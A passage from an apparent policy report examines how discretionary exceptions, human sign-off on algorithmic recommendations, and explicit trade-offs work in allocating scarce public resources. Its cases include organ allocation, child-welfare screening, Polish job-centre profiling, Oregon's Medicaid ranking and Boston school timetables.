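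### Asking for an exception in writing

Liver patients already have a formal route to a different kind of exception. An adult's place on the liver list depends largely on a score that estimates the risk of dying soon without a transplant. The score is calculated mostly from blood tests, and it understates the danger for some patients. For example, a woman with liver cancer may have a low score while her tumour grows towards the point where a transplant can no longer help her.

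Doctors can request a higher score for a patient waiting for a liver. Many patients with liver cancer meet standard criteria and receive a set score without a vote. Unusual cases go to the National Liver Review Board, which in 2019 replaced regional boards that had decided similar cases differently. Specialists from transplant programmes around the country read the written request, apply published guidance and vote. If they refuse, the patient's transplant centre can appeal. If the request succeeds, the patient competes with everyone else in the match run using the new score.

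The board decides before anyone knows which liver is coming or whom the patient will overtake, so it is difficult to favour one patient over a particular rival. A coordinator decides with a specific organ to place and a surgeon on the phone. The formal process also leaves a record of failed requests, but nobody records which surgeons a coordinator didn't think to call.

Formal exceptions can still be too generous. For years, liver cancer patients with exception scores received transplants more readily than other patients on the list. These exceptions were on record, which made them much easier to correct than informal favours. OPTN could see the problem, and in 2015 it changed the rule for everyone by delaying and capping the extra points.

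A board couldn't replace the coordinator, because a kidney that has been on ice for hours can't wait for a panel to deliberate. The liver board also deals with unusual patients, while the coordinator has to place an unusual organ. The number of livers allocated out of sequence kept increasing after the board began work. But a board could take over the decisions that can wait, and OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024) included a framework for a kidney review board.

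### Exceptions that narrowed a gap

Discretion can also work in favour of disadvantaged groups. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child maltreatment tool that Green discusses gives each report a risk score, and call screeners decide whether to investigate the family. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers. If the county had followed the scores alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children, but with the workers deciding, the gap was 9 points.

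The workers told the researchers that they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what the tool left out. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the workers as having reduced racial bias by overriding mistaken decisions. The county later supplied corrected data, and the main finding held up in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). But a smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the workers investigated the right families, because proving that would require knowing which children were in danger.

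*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' apparently opposite result because they compared workers who had a tool with the tool alone, whereas the experiment compared workers with and without one. Perhaps seeing a low score reminds a worker that a particular Black family looks much like other low-risk families, while the worker can still discount a high score that rests on a long history of contact with public agencies.

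An investigation is a burden, and sparing one family doesn't normally impose it on another. The St. Louis caseworkers who departed from simple rules are a closer comparison for exceptions that give somebody a scarce place. *Discretionary Trees* (2023) reports that they mostly made these departures for households that would count as less vulnerable.

In this respect, the exceptions resemble those for kidneys, where better-off people also did well. But households given more intensive help through an exception gained more than randomly chosen households would have, and those moved to less intensive help showed no corresponding loss, so the caseworkers seem to have known who would benefit. The study of paired kidneys found no clear advantage of that kind.

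The officials' position may explain part of the difference. A call screener in Allegheny County has a report on every family she decides about, including those with no one to advocate for them. A transplant coordinator in a hurry deals with whichever surgeons answer the phone, and she sees the patients she skips only as entries on a list.

### Telling a justified exception from a favour

Recipients' characteristics can raise suspicion about exceptions without showing whether that suspicion is justified. A 70-year-old with private insurance may be the right recipient for an older kidney that a 30-year-old should refuse. To judge the exceptions, an auditor would need to know how likely the organ was to go unused when staff departed from the list's order.

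Suppose a procurement organisation sends 1,000 kidneys out of sequence and surgeons transplant 900 of them. Of 1,000 kidneys that looked just as hard to place at the same hour but stayed in sequence, surgeons transplanted 600. The exceptions produced about 300 extra transplants, but surgeons would have transplanted about 600 of the kidneys through the list anyway, probably mostly into different people. If the organisation saved its exceptions for kidneys with only a 20% chance of being transplanted in sequence, and still placed 900 out of 1,000, it would gain 700 transplants and displace about 200 people.

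Finding kidneys that are truly alike is the hard part. The auditor would need a log that nobody can overwrite, recording each kidney's condition, including its anatomy, and the time of every offer and refusal. If some coordinators give up on the list early and others late, and the shift rota decides who handles which donor, an auditor could compare their results much as Angelova and colleagues compared bail judges. At present even the stated reasons for exceptions are missing. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied transplants at the University of Wisconsin and had no standardised data on why the kidneys had left the sequence.

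Favouritism towards a centre and favouritism towards a patient need separate tests. For centres, the auditor can check which others had recently accepted similar kidneys and could have answered in time. A higher acceptance rate or faster decisions would give the coordinator a reason for calling the centre she chose. She would need a stronger justification if calls repeatedly went to a centre with a worse record and a business connection. Transplant records don't list business interests, so the organisations would have to declare them.

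Patients who receive a kidney through an exception should be compared with higher-ranked patients at the same centre who could have used the same kidney. If the two groups had similar health and prospects, but the recipients more often had private insurance, the centre would need to justify its choices. Following both groups for a few years would show whether those choices did any good.

Shelters and relief agencies could run the same checks, but they would also need to keep the requests they refuse. Suppose an agency grants 30 of 40 requests from large charities and three of ten from small ones. A file of granted exceptions would show only that large charities received more of them. Adding the refusals would show that large charities asked more often and that the agency granted 75% of their requests, compared with 30% for small charities. Even a complete file would leave out the people who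 never asked, so the agency would have to compare the names in it with the waiting list.

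## Does human sign-off provide real review and accountability?

A complete file would also name the person who approved each exception. Someone usually signs off on routine allocations too, and agencies cite those signatures when critics ask how they control an algorithm. A signature may mean that someone checked for errors, that someone is accountable for the result, or neither. For example, a dispatcher can be blamed for an error she could not have seen, and a caseworker who catches every mistake may not be accountable to anyone.

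### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

To measure how well reviewers catch errors, researchers need cases where they know the algorithm was wrong. A fault in Allegheny County's child maltreatment tool created such cases after the tool launched in August 2016. Some searches of the public records used to calculate scores returned zeros, so a father with three earlier reports might have been counted as having none. Call screeners therefore saw wrong scores for some families, though most of those scores were close to the correct figure.

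De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores screeners saw with recalculated ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15 out of 20, screeners sent almost 60% of those with understated scores for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. The results of the investigations supported these choices, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

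The highest scores also triggered a flag, and a screener then needed a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated. Screeners chose to send 66% of all flagged reports for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The screeners may never have noticed that any score was wrong. The errors weren't random, and families whose scores were too low tended to be at higher risk. A screener who read the file and acted on it would have produced the same pattern without suspecting the software. Acting on the file protects the child, but it doesn't alert the agency to the software fault.

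The 57% figure also needs to be compared with how screeners treated similar reports without a flag, because they would have treated both alike if they had ignored the mistaken flags. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) made that comparison in a second paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and the investigated families were less likely to need help. Only 41 reports had a mistaken flag, so the evidence is weak.

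Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where an official fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where she acts on a false alarm. The Allegheny screeners mostly avoided errors of omission, but may have made some errors of commission when rejecting the recommendation meant going to a supervisor.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. They heard the call, could open the original records and had time to read them. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. The tool displayed a score without the facts behind it. Showing those facts might have exposed the zeros, or persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records. Because the study was retrospective, it can't separate these influences.

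### What people do with advice

Green, however, has doubts about overseers, partly because people in experiments discounted accurate advice from an algorithm and relied on inaccurate advice.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias, or undue deference to machines, in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert, though they may have followed both too readily.

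The second experiment found selective adherence, which means accepting advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The third experiment tested civil servants and didn't find this pattern. It took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and the scandal may have made officials more careful.

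In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers can reject bad advice only when their intuition is better than the algorithm. Similarly, if a caseworker and an intake form both assume that a woman with somewhere to sleep is safe, the caseworker's approval does not check that assumption.

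Training may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. The cadets changed their answers less often in response to advice, and they paid more attention to signs that the adviser was reliable, such as testing and error rates, than to whether it was a human or an AI. The study couldn't show that their training caused the difference. The paper also cites research in which the best remedies for automation bias made people check the output independently. Fogliato and colleagues say that a simpler remedy, asking people to decide before they see the recommendation, has had mixed results.

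Human sign-off is a more plausible safeguard against bad inputs than against bad forecasts, because a reviewer can check the inputs but can't yet know whether a forecast is right. A screener can look up how many earlier reports a family has, but not whether a child will be safe next year. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where, unlike in forecasting, a correct answer already exists and a person could in principle find it.

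### Polish clerks and the one-in-a-hundred override

In 2014, Poland introduced a scoring system at public job centres, which didn't have the resources to help everyone. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of data to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About 30% went into the third profile, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

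Clerks had the final say, but according to early statistics they rejected the computer's result in just under one case in 100. Most lacked the time to consider each decision, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

Clerks who stayed silent did not necessarily trust the system. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff also worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. They may have done this during the interview, when they had to match a person's description of his main obstacle to one of 22 set answers. A clerk who wanted a man in the second profile could presumably pick an answer that put him there. The record would then show that the clerk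 had accepted the computer's result, and the override rate would make the algorithm look better than it was.

Officials' formal powers don't reliably predict what they will do. Allegheny's screeners declined to investigate a third of flagged reports, even though each refusal needed a supervisor's approval. Polish clerks hardly ever overrode their system, though they already had the power to. The two tools did different jobs, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the contrast supports *How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, which finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all affect how well frontline staff oversee an algorithm. The study criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking.

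### Losing practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about factories and power plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a deeper problem. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, who must watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when it does. People find this difficult because they can't concentrate for long on a screen where almost nothing happens. When operators do have to take over, they have had little recent practice, and the situation is probably unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

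Bainbridge's argument poses a problem for systems that leave people only selected exceptions to decide. A caseworker who used to decide 500 cases a year might decide ten if the system deferred 2% of them. A new colleague would need 50 years to see as many cases as the caseworker used to see in a year. The agency could send all the deferred cases to a few specialists, but they would see only difficult ones and might lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Bainbridge also observed that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, which their successors won't have. Many of the Allegheny screeners had similarly learned their work before they had an algorithm.

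Recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between patients or heavier workloads may explain some of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also unlike judging a housing claim. Still, a fall within months suggests that agencies shouldn't assume experienced staff will keep their skills.

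Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on a simulator. A housing agency could similarly have caseworkers decide a few cases each week before seeing the algorithm's answer. This would take time that many agencies are trying to save.

### When nobody has time

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He blamed a shortage of staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was speaking about AI tasks in general, not decisions about who gets food aid or farm payments. He wanted AI agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a human in the loop only on closely monitored networks with a good system for managing risk. At the same event,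 an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop.

Staffing cuts can also make human review superficial without formally ending it. Suppose two reviewers share 400 allocations a week and each has 30 hours to check them, which gives nine minutes per case. If one leaves, the other has four and a half minutes per case. She may stop phoning claimants, then stop opening the original records, while the agency can still report that a person approves every allocation.

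An agency in that position would do better to send fewer cases for review, or to admit that it decides the rest automatically. Rojas's suggestion that AI should do the work and report back at least makes clear who does what. Someone can still answer for the rule even if nobody reviews each result, as long as the agency names that person.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong with an automated system, blame can fall on the nearest person working with it, even though that person had limited control. This protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

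One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but operators thought it had closed because of a control panel light that showed only whether the control system had signalled it to close. Many accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although the panel's designers had given them misleading information. A clerk who approves a score based on false zeros is in much the same position.

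An algorithm can also shield the person who follows it from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new policy recommended against money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail, for anyone at low or moderate risk, but the method for calculating risk stayed the same. If judges had used the algorithm only for information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

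Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%. The policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which may explain part of the increase, though Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, near the line between moderate and high risk. For example, if judges had been lenient in 40 of every 100 such cases, they would now be lenient in 52 to 56.

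Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, for whom the prediction would have added almost nothing to what a judge already knew.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the people who designed it. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted, or followed it to save effort. Protection from blame isn't always harmful, since without it a judge who fears a bad headline may detain people she ought to release.

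Elish and Albright describe blame shifting in opposite directions, and both shifts can happen in the same office. A supervisor ordinarily won't blame a clerk for accepting the computer's result, but after a scandal the agency can point out that she approved it.

Everyday blame affects when officials override. Suppose an official expects *f* units of blame for following a bad recommendation and *d* units for departing from a good one. Let *q* be the chance, in her view, that the recommendation is wrong. By the same reasoning as the break-even condition for useful overrides, overriding is the safer choice for her only when

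*q* > *d* / (*d* + *f*).

An official who wants to avoid blame will compare the blame for wrongly overriding the algorithm with the blame for wrongly accepting its recommendation. If the two are equal, she will override whenever she thinks the algorithm is more likely wrong than right. If wrongly overriding brings nine times as much blame, she will override only when she is more than 90% sure the algorithm is wrong. Because she is weighing blame instead of harm to claimants, she can protect herself by accepting a recommendation that she believes will hurt someone.

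More accountability can improve review if it applies when officials approve an algorithm's recommendation as well as when they override it. *Computer Says No* (2021) reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. It suggests putting decision-makers in direct contact with the people affected. When resources are scarce, such contact could also make officials more likely to favour the claimants they have met.

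### What missing records prevent

In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) helped distribute scarce ventilators and protective equipment across the United States. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes FEMA, found in *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021) that unreliable data made WebEOC, the system that handled requests, a poor basis for allocation decisions.

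Unreliable records also make it hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards. If a state asked for 500 ventilators and received 100, a clerk may have entered the request twice, a manager may have cut it, or another state may have had a stronger claim, in which case perhaps nobody is at fault. Without a reliable log, the state can't show that FEMA treated it unfairly, and an official who decided well can't prove it. Records that staff can rewrite, like those of organ refusals in the transplant data, may be worse than missing records because the information in them can be false.

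### Conditions for real authority

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes that European guidance requires human oversight to be more than "just a token gesture", but adds that nobody has fully defined what makes it meaningful. Evidence from Allegheny County, Poland and Kentucky suggests some conditions for meaningful oversight.

A reviewer needs enough time to look into a case and information that doesn't come from the algorithm, either the original record or a way to reach the claimant. If she sees only a score and the system's summary, she sees the same false zeros. She also needs to know who would lose out if she changed the result.

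The official who signs off must also have the power to refuse a recommendation while the capacity is still available, and the agency must protect her if she uses it. If supervisors demand reasons for every override but never ask about approvals, approving becomes the safe choice. The agency should not judge an official more harshly for a reasoned refusal that turns out badly than for a careless approval that does.

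These conditions allow a person to review a decision, but other people still need a way to judge the review. Officials should record their reasons for every override and for a random sample of approvals, since otherwise only officials who depart from the algorithm leave a record of their reasoning. The agency should publish override rates by office and by reason. A rate near zero, or a large gap between similar offices, is a good reason to ask questions. But if the agency rewards a particular rate, officials will produce it whether or not the overrides make sense.

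Claimants need a way to appeal because they may know about an error that isn't in any file. People profiled by the Polish system couldn't challenge the result or demand that a person intervene. Appeals also need to reach someone who can correct the rule if the same error affects others.

Finally, a named official should answer for the rule itself, because otherwise the clerk who applies it is the only person left to blame. She can explain how she read a file, but not why age counts for more than disability if someone else chose the weights. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that unknown experts set the Polish selection rules, and that officials justified keeping the rules secret by presenting the system as technical and scientific.

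Meeting all these conditions is expensive and makes little sense when an agency is allocating warehouse space for an afternoon. The agency could instead let the algorithm decide, keep a record and name the person responsible for the rule, but it shouldn't present a signature alone as a review.

### Testing the signature

An auditor could test the review by adding cases with known answers to the normal workload. She might take 100 closed cases, change the names, put a fault into 50 and make sure the other 50 are sound. In some of the faulty cases, the score would depend on a zero that the original record shows to be wrong. In others, a reviewer could find the problem only by making a phone call. Staff would know about the testing but not which cases were tests. The agency would remove the test cases before they could affect a real allocation.

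The results might look like this for three offices:

| Office | Faulty cases changed | Sound cases changed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 10% |
| B | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| C | 30 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 35% |

Offices A and B have the same override rate, but reviewers at B can't tell a faulty case from a sound one. Office A rarely intervenes but is usually right when it does. Office C catches most of the faults, but this is based on only 50 faulty cases, so its true detection rate could be from about 46% to 72%. Whether C is the best office depends on how much harm its mistaken changes do.

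The auditor should repeat the test in busy weeks. If Office C catches 60% of the faults in a quiet week and 20% when the queue doubles, the agency knows roughly how many cases its staff can review. The auditor could also check system logs to see whether reviewers opened the original records. To look for skill loss, the auditor could have staff decide some cases without the algorithm's advice, then compare those who learned the job before the algorithm arrived with those who joined later.

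Tests with invented claimants can't measure officials' fear of getting into trouble, because the decisions have no consequences for them. To study that fear, the auditor needs real cases that went badly, some where the official followed the algorithm and some where the official overrode it. The auditor would check whether managers investigated both kinds equally, and what happened to the officials' appraisals. Confidential interviews might reveal workarounds like those in Poland. The auditor should also trace a sample of overrides to see whether the allocation actually changed.

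To test accountability, the auditor could pick 20 people whom the agency refused and ask it to reconstruct each decision. The agency should be able to produce the data as they stood at the time, the algorithm's recommendation, any reasons the reviewer recorded, and the name of the official responsible for the rule. The auditor would then check whether any successful appeals reached that official, and whether the official corrected the rule for other claimants or only reopened the one case.

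## Can trade-offs be put before political decision-makers?

An official can answer for a rule only if she knew, when she approved it, who would lose out. Politicians often approve programmes without deciding this. *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges* (Coyle and Weller, 2020) argues that machine learning makes that decision harder to avoid, because developers need an explicit objective, and writing one down may expose trade-offs that had been implicit.

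In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle gives the example of government loans to businesses hit by a pandemic. A government needs only some eligibility criteria to make these loans, and can avoid deciding whether the money should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. An algorithm that picks the borrowers has to maximise something, such as jobs saved, repayments or a mixture of the two, so somebody has to decide how much each counts.

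Coyle doesn't see the vagueness as a failure. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. She writes that compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". A legislature that first had to agree on the purpose of every programme might pass very few of them.

This is a good defence of vagueness about reasons, but a weaker defence of vagueness about results. In the airlift example, one minister may want 20 pallets for the valley because its people are poor, and another because winter will soon close its only track. They can both vote for 20 pallets without agreeing on why. If they voted only for "due regard to remote areas", someone else would have to choose the number of pallets.

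Chinitz (2014), in *Governing the allocation of scarce resources*, recalls a 1980s account of how Britain rationed kidney dialysis by quietly denying it to patients over 65. Keeping the policy vague let politicians avoid an argument, but it left those patients without a published rule to challenge.

Software ends this kind of vagueness without necessarily involving a politician. When Britain cancelled school exams in 2020, the government wanted to prevent grade inflation and treat pupils fairly. The algorithm put most weight on matching each school's past results, so it marked down strong pupils at schools that usually did badly. It left out small classes, which are common in private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the algorithm's results and used teachers' predictions. Coyle points out that nobody had publicly stated the aim of preventing grade inflation beforehand,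 so statisticians had no chance to warn about the consequences.

Developers can make such choices without noticing. Manley observes in *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (2020) that they often count every kind of error equally, which is itself a policy. A tool built for police in Durham, England, instead counted releasing someone who goes on to commit violence as worse than detaining someone harmless, so it made about twice as many of the second error as the first. Mulligan and Bamberger worry in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies settle questions like this when they buy software, without the deliberation they would give an ordinary rule.

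Politicians don't need to understand the code to take back these decisions. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) argues that they can reason about machine learning by considering its trade-offs, much as they already do when they set time limits for court cases. Four examples show how this has worked in practice, although elected politicians had the deciding vote in only one of them.

### Oregon's ranked list

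In 1987, Oregon stopped paying for organ transplants under Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia who needed a bone marrow transplant, died amid heavy publicity. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, wanted Oregon to insure more people and, when money ran short, to drop the least effective treatments instead of dropping patients. A 1989 law set up a commission to rank treatments. Legislators would decide how far down the list the state would pay, but they couldn't change the order.

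The commission's first list, in 1990, covered 709 pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as pneumonia and antibiotics, according to Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*. A formula divided the cost of each treatment by the improvement in a patient's quality of life, multiplied by the number of years the improvement would last. David Hadorn's *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991) gives some of the figures. A tooth cap cost $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four years. Removing an inflamed appendix cost $5,744 and gained 0.97 for 48 years. The cost of each quality-adjusted year was therefore

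tooth cap: 38 / (0.08 × 4) = $119

appendix: 5,744 / (0.97 × 48) = $123.

The tooth cap ranked slightly higher than the appendix operation. The arithmetic is correct, since the price of one operation would buy about 150 tooth caps, which together produce 48 quality-adjusted years, compared with 46.6 from the operation. But the result depends on letting many small benefits outweigh one person's life, and the commissioners realized they didn't accept this only when they saw the list. DiPrete and Coffman (2007), who both worked for the state on the plan, record in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the ranking conflicted substantially with every member's judgment. They concluded that the formula could measure the cost of treating a condition but not the importance of treating it.

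Poor data may have harmed Oregon's ranking as much as the formula did. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the 1990 list with published economic studies and found a correlation of −0.08, so the list matched those estimates no better than a random ordering would. People can also make mistakes when they correct a ranking. In Baron and Ubel's experiments, participants wanted to move expensive treatments up the list even when it was based on their own ratings, apparently because they paid more attention to benefits than to costs.

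The commission gave up the formula and ranked 17 broad categories of care. The top category was treatment that prevents death from an acute illness and leads to full recovery, and the second was maternity care. The commissioners then sorted treatments within each category by effectiveness and cost, and moved individual treatments by hand. They drew on 12 public hearings, about 50 focus groups and a survey of 1,001 people. But Bodenheimer (1997) reports in *The Oregon Health Plan* that two-thirds of those at the community forums were health care providers and only 5% were Medicaid recipients.

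Oregon's legislators received a ranked list of more than 700 treatments and chose to fund the first 587. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying it undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. The commission dropped the survey results and ranked treatments by their effect on the chance of death or disability, which left 85% of them in almost the same place. The plan was approved in 1993, began in February 1994 and had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid by 1997.

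By then complaints about the list were rare, and Kitzhaber had become governor. Bodenheimer's explanation is that the plan gave people more than it took away, and the line sat so low that most treatments below it did little good. Doctors and health plans also found ways to provide some of those treatments anyway. The rarity of complaints and Kitzhaber's election are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that voters will accept open rationing.

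Legislators could see the trade-off clearly, but they soon found that federal officials limited how far they could act on it. In 1997 legislators tried to move the line up from 581 to 574, and federal officials allowed only 578. The line hasn't moved since 2012, because federal officials stopped accepting any move that would reduce benefits, according to Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

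Oregon must now stop using the line. The 2026 list has 641 items, of which the state funds 470, according to *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026), the state's draft plan for the change. From 1 January 2027, officials will approve or refuse care according to medical necessity, and the list will only guide that judgment. In a February letter to legislators, the Oregon Health Authority (2026) quoted a federal ruling that the state can no longer refuse care because of its "ranked position". A bill to update state law accordingly failed, and not everyone in the group that planned the transition endorsed ending the list, according to *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (Oregon Health Authority, 2025).

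The need to choose remains. In July, KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026) reported that Oregon was considering offering fewer benefits and limiting treatments.

### Boston's school timetable

A school bus can serve three schools in a morning if they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, but only one if they all start at 8:30. Late starts are therefore scarce when the number of buses is fixed. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built two connected tools for Boston's public schools. One planned the bus routes, and the other searched for start times that balanced transport costs against other aims, such as letting teenagers sleep later.

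The district adopted the routes, which cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, and used the algorithm again the next year, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*. In *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019), Bertsimas and his co-authors put the savings at $5 million a year.

Boston's plan to change school start times lasted about two weeks. In December 2017 the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a new policy on start times, and 105 of the city's 125 schools were due to change (WBUR, 2017). The share of pupils in grades 7 to 12 starting at 8 a.m. or later would rise from 27% to more than 94% (Associated Press, 2017). But nearly half of elementary pupils would start at 7:30 or earlier, according to the Boston Teachers Union, and many families faced a two-hour shift, as Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not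 implement new school start times* reported.

Officials said they had moved the younger children to keep transport costs down. Parents replied that they would have to pay for more after-school care because school would end so early. The Boston branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, warned that families of colour would suffer most. On 22 December Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the timetable. He wrote that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended", as quoted in GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017).

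The committee had voted for a general policy, but parents were judging specific start times. A rise from 27% to 94% looks less successful beside the number of six-year-olds who would start at 7:15. The protest wasn't a neutral judgment either, because people who stood to lose a convenient start time knew exactly what they were losing and probably had more reason to come to a meeting than those who might gain one. Chang maintained that the existing times were themselves unfair, and withdrawing the plan kept them in place.

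San Francisco tried a different process. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded, and describes how researchers in San Francisco gave principals, parents, administrators and transport staff interactive tools for exploring possible timetables and their trade-offs. Delarue, Zhen Lian and Martin report in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* that the district changed the times of all 133 schools in August 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year. Comparing the two cities can't show that the tools caused the different outcomes, because the plans and the politics also differed.

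*Let's Have a Conversation* also develops language-model agents that could help people explore options in ordinary words. A parent thinks that a school shouldn't start before 8:30 rather than thinking about weights. The running example has only ten schools and three possible start times, yet it allows 3¹⁰, or 59,049, timetables. Nobody can compare them all, so the person or system that chooses which few to show has a large influence on the result.

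### Food baskets and donated food

Planners at the World Food Programme (WFP) can use its Optimus system to look for the cheapest food basket that meets nutritional targets, or to see what they would lose by demanding faster delivery. *The Nutritious Supply Chain* (2021), by Koen Peters and colleagues, reports that the method cut costs in Iraq by more than a tenth while supplying 98% of the nutritional targets. WFP has also used it in Syria and Yemen.

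The money saved could feed other families, but an average can hide a shortage of one nutrient. A basket with full amounts of ten nutrients and only 78% of the iron a family needs would also average 98%. Whoever approves the basket should see the iron figure separately, along with who is most at risk of anaemia. WFP's planners and managers make these choices, so the case shows that specialists can use such comparisons but doesn't show whether ministers can.

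The WeBuildAI project went further in letting affected people set the priorities. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food and drive it to organisations that need it. A dispatcher has to decide whether to send a load of bread to a nearby pantry or to a poorer neighbourhood 20 minutes further on.

Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own priorities. They either chose between pairs of imaginary recipients, so that software could learn their preferences, or wrote down how many points each factor was worth. For every donation, each person's model ranked the possible recipients, and the system combined the rankings by awarding points for each place. If a pantry ranked first of three in one model and last in another, it would get two points from the first and none from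 the second. The dispatcher saw the recipients with the highest totals and made the final choice.

Tested on past donations, the combined model sent more food to poorer areas with little change in distance. Building it also revealed that the charity's staff had been making inconsistent decisions. The participants still had to agree on how much each group's vote should count. They gave staff nearly half the total, recipient organisations about a quarter, and volunteers and donors the rest. People who eat the food took part only through the organisations that serve them. WeBuildAI therefore still requires people to choose weights, but the choice is now about how much say each group gets, which non-specialists can argue about.

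### A briefing a council could use

The cases suggest what to show a politician. Suppose a school district has 8,000 older pupils and 12,000 younger ones and is considering a later start time for the older group. The figures are invented.

| | A. Keep current times | B. Later starts, same buses | C. Later starts, more buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pupils starting at 8:00 or later | 2,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
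| Younger pupils starting before 7:30 | 500 | 5,000 | 500 |
| Families needing more after-school care | None | 1,500 to 3,500 | 0 to 300 |
| Extra cost per year | None | None | $6 million ($4 million to $9 million) |
| Who loses most | 6,000 older pupils who keep an early start | Parents of younger pupils who can't change their shifts | Whoever the money would have helped, for example through 60 teaching posts |

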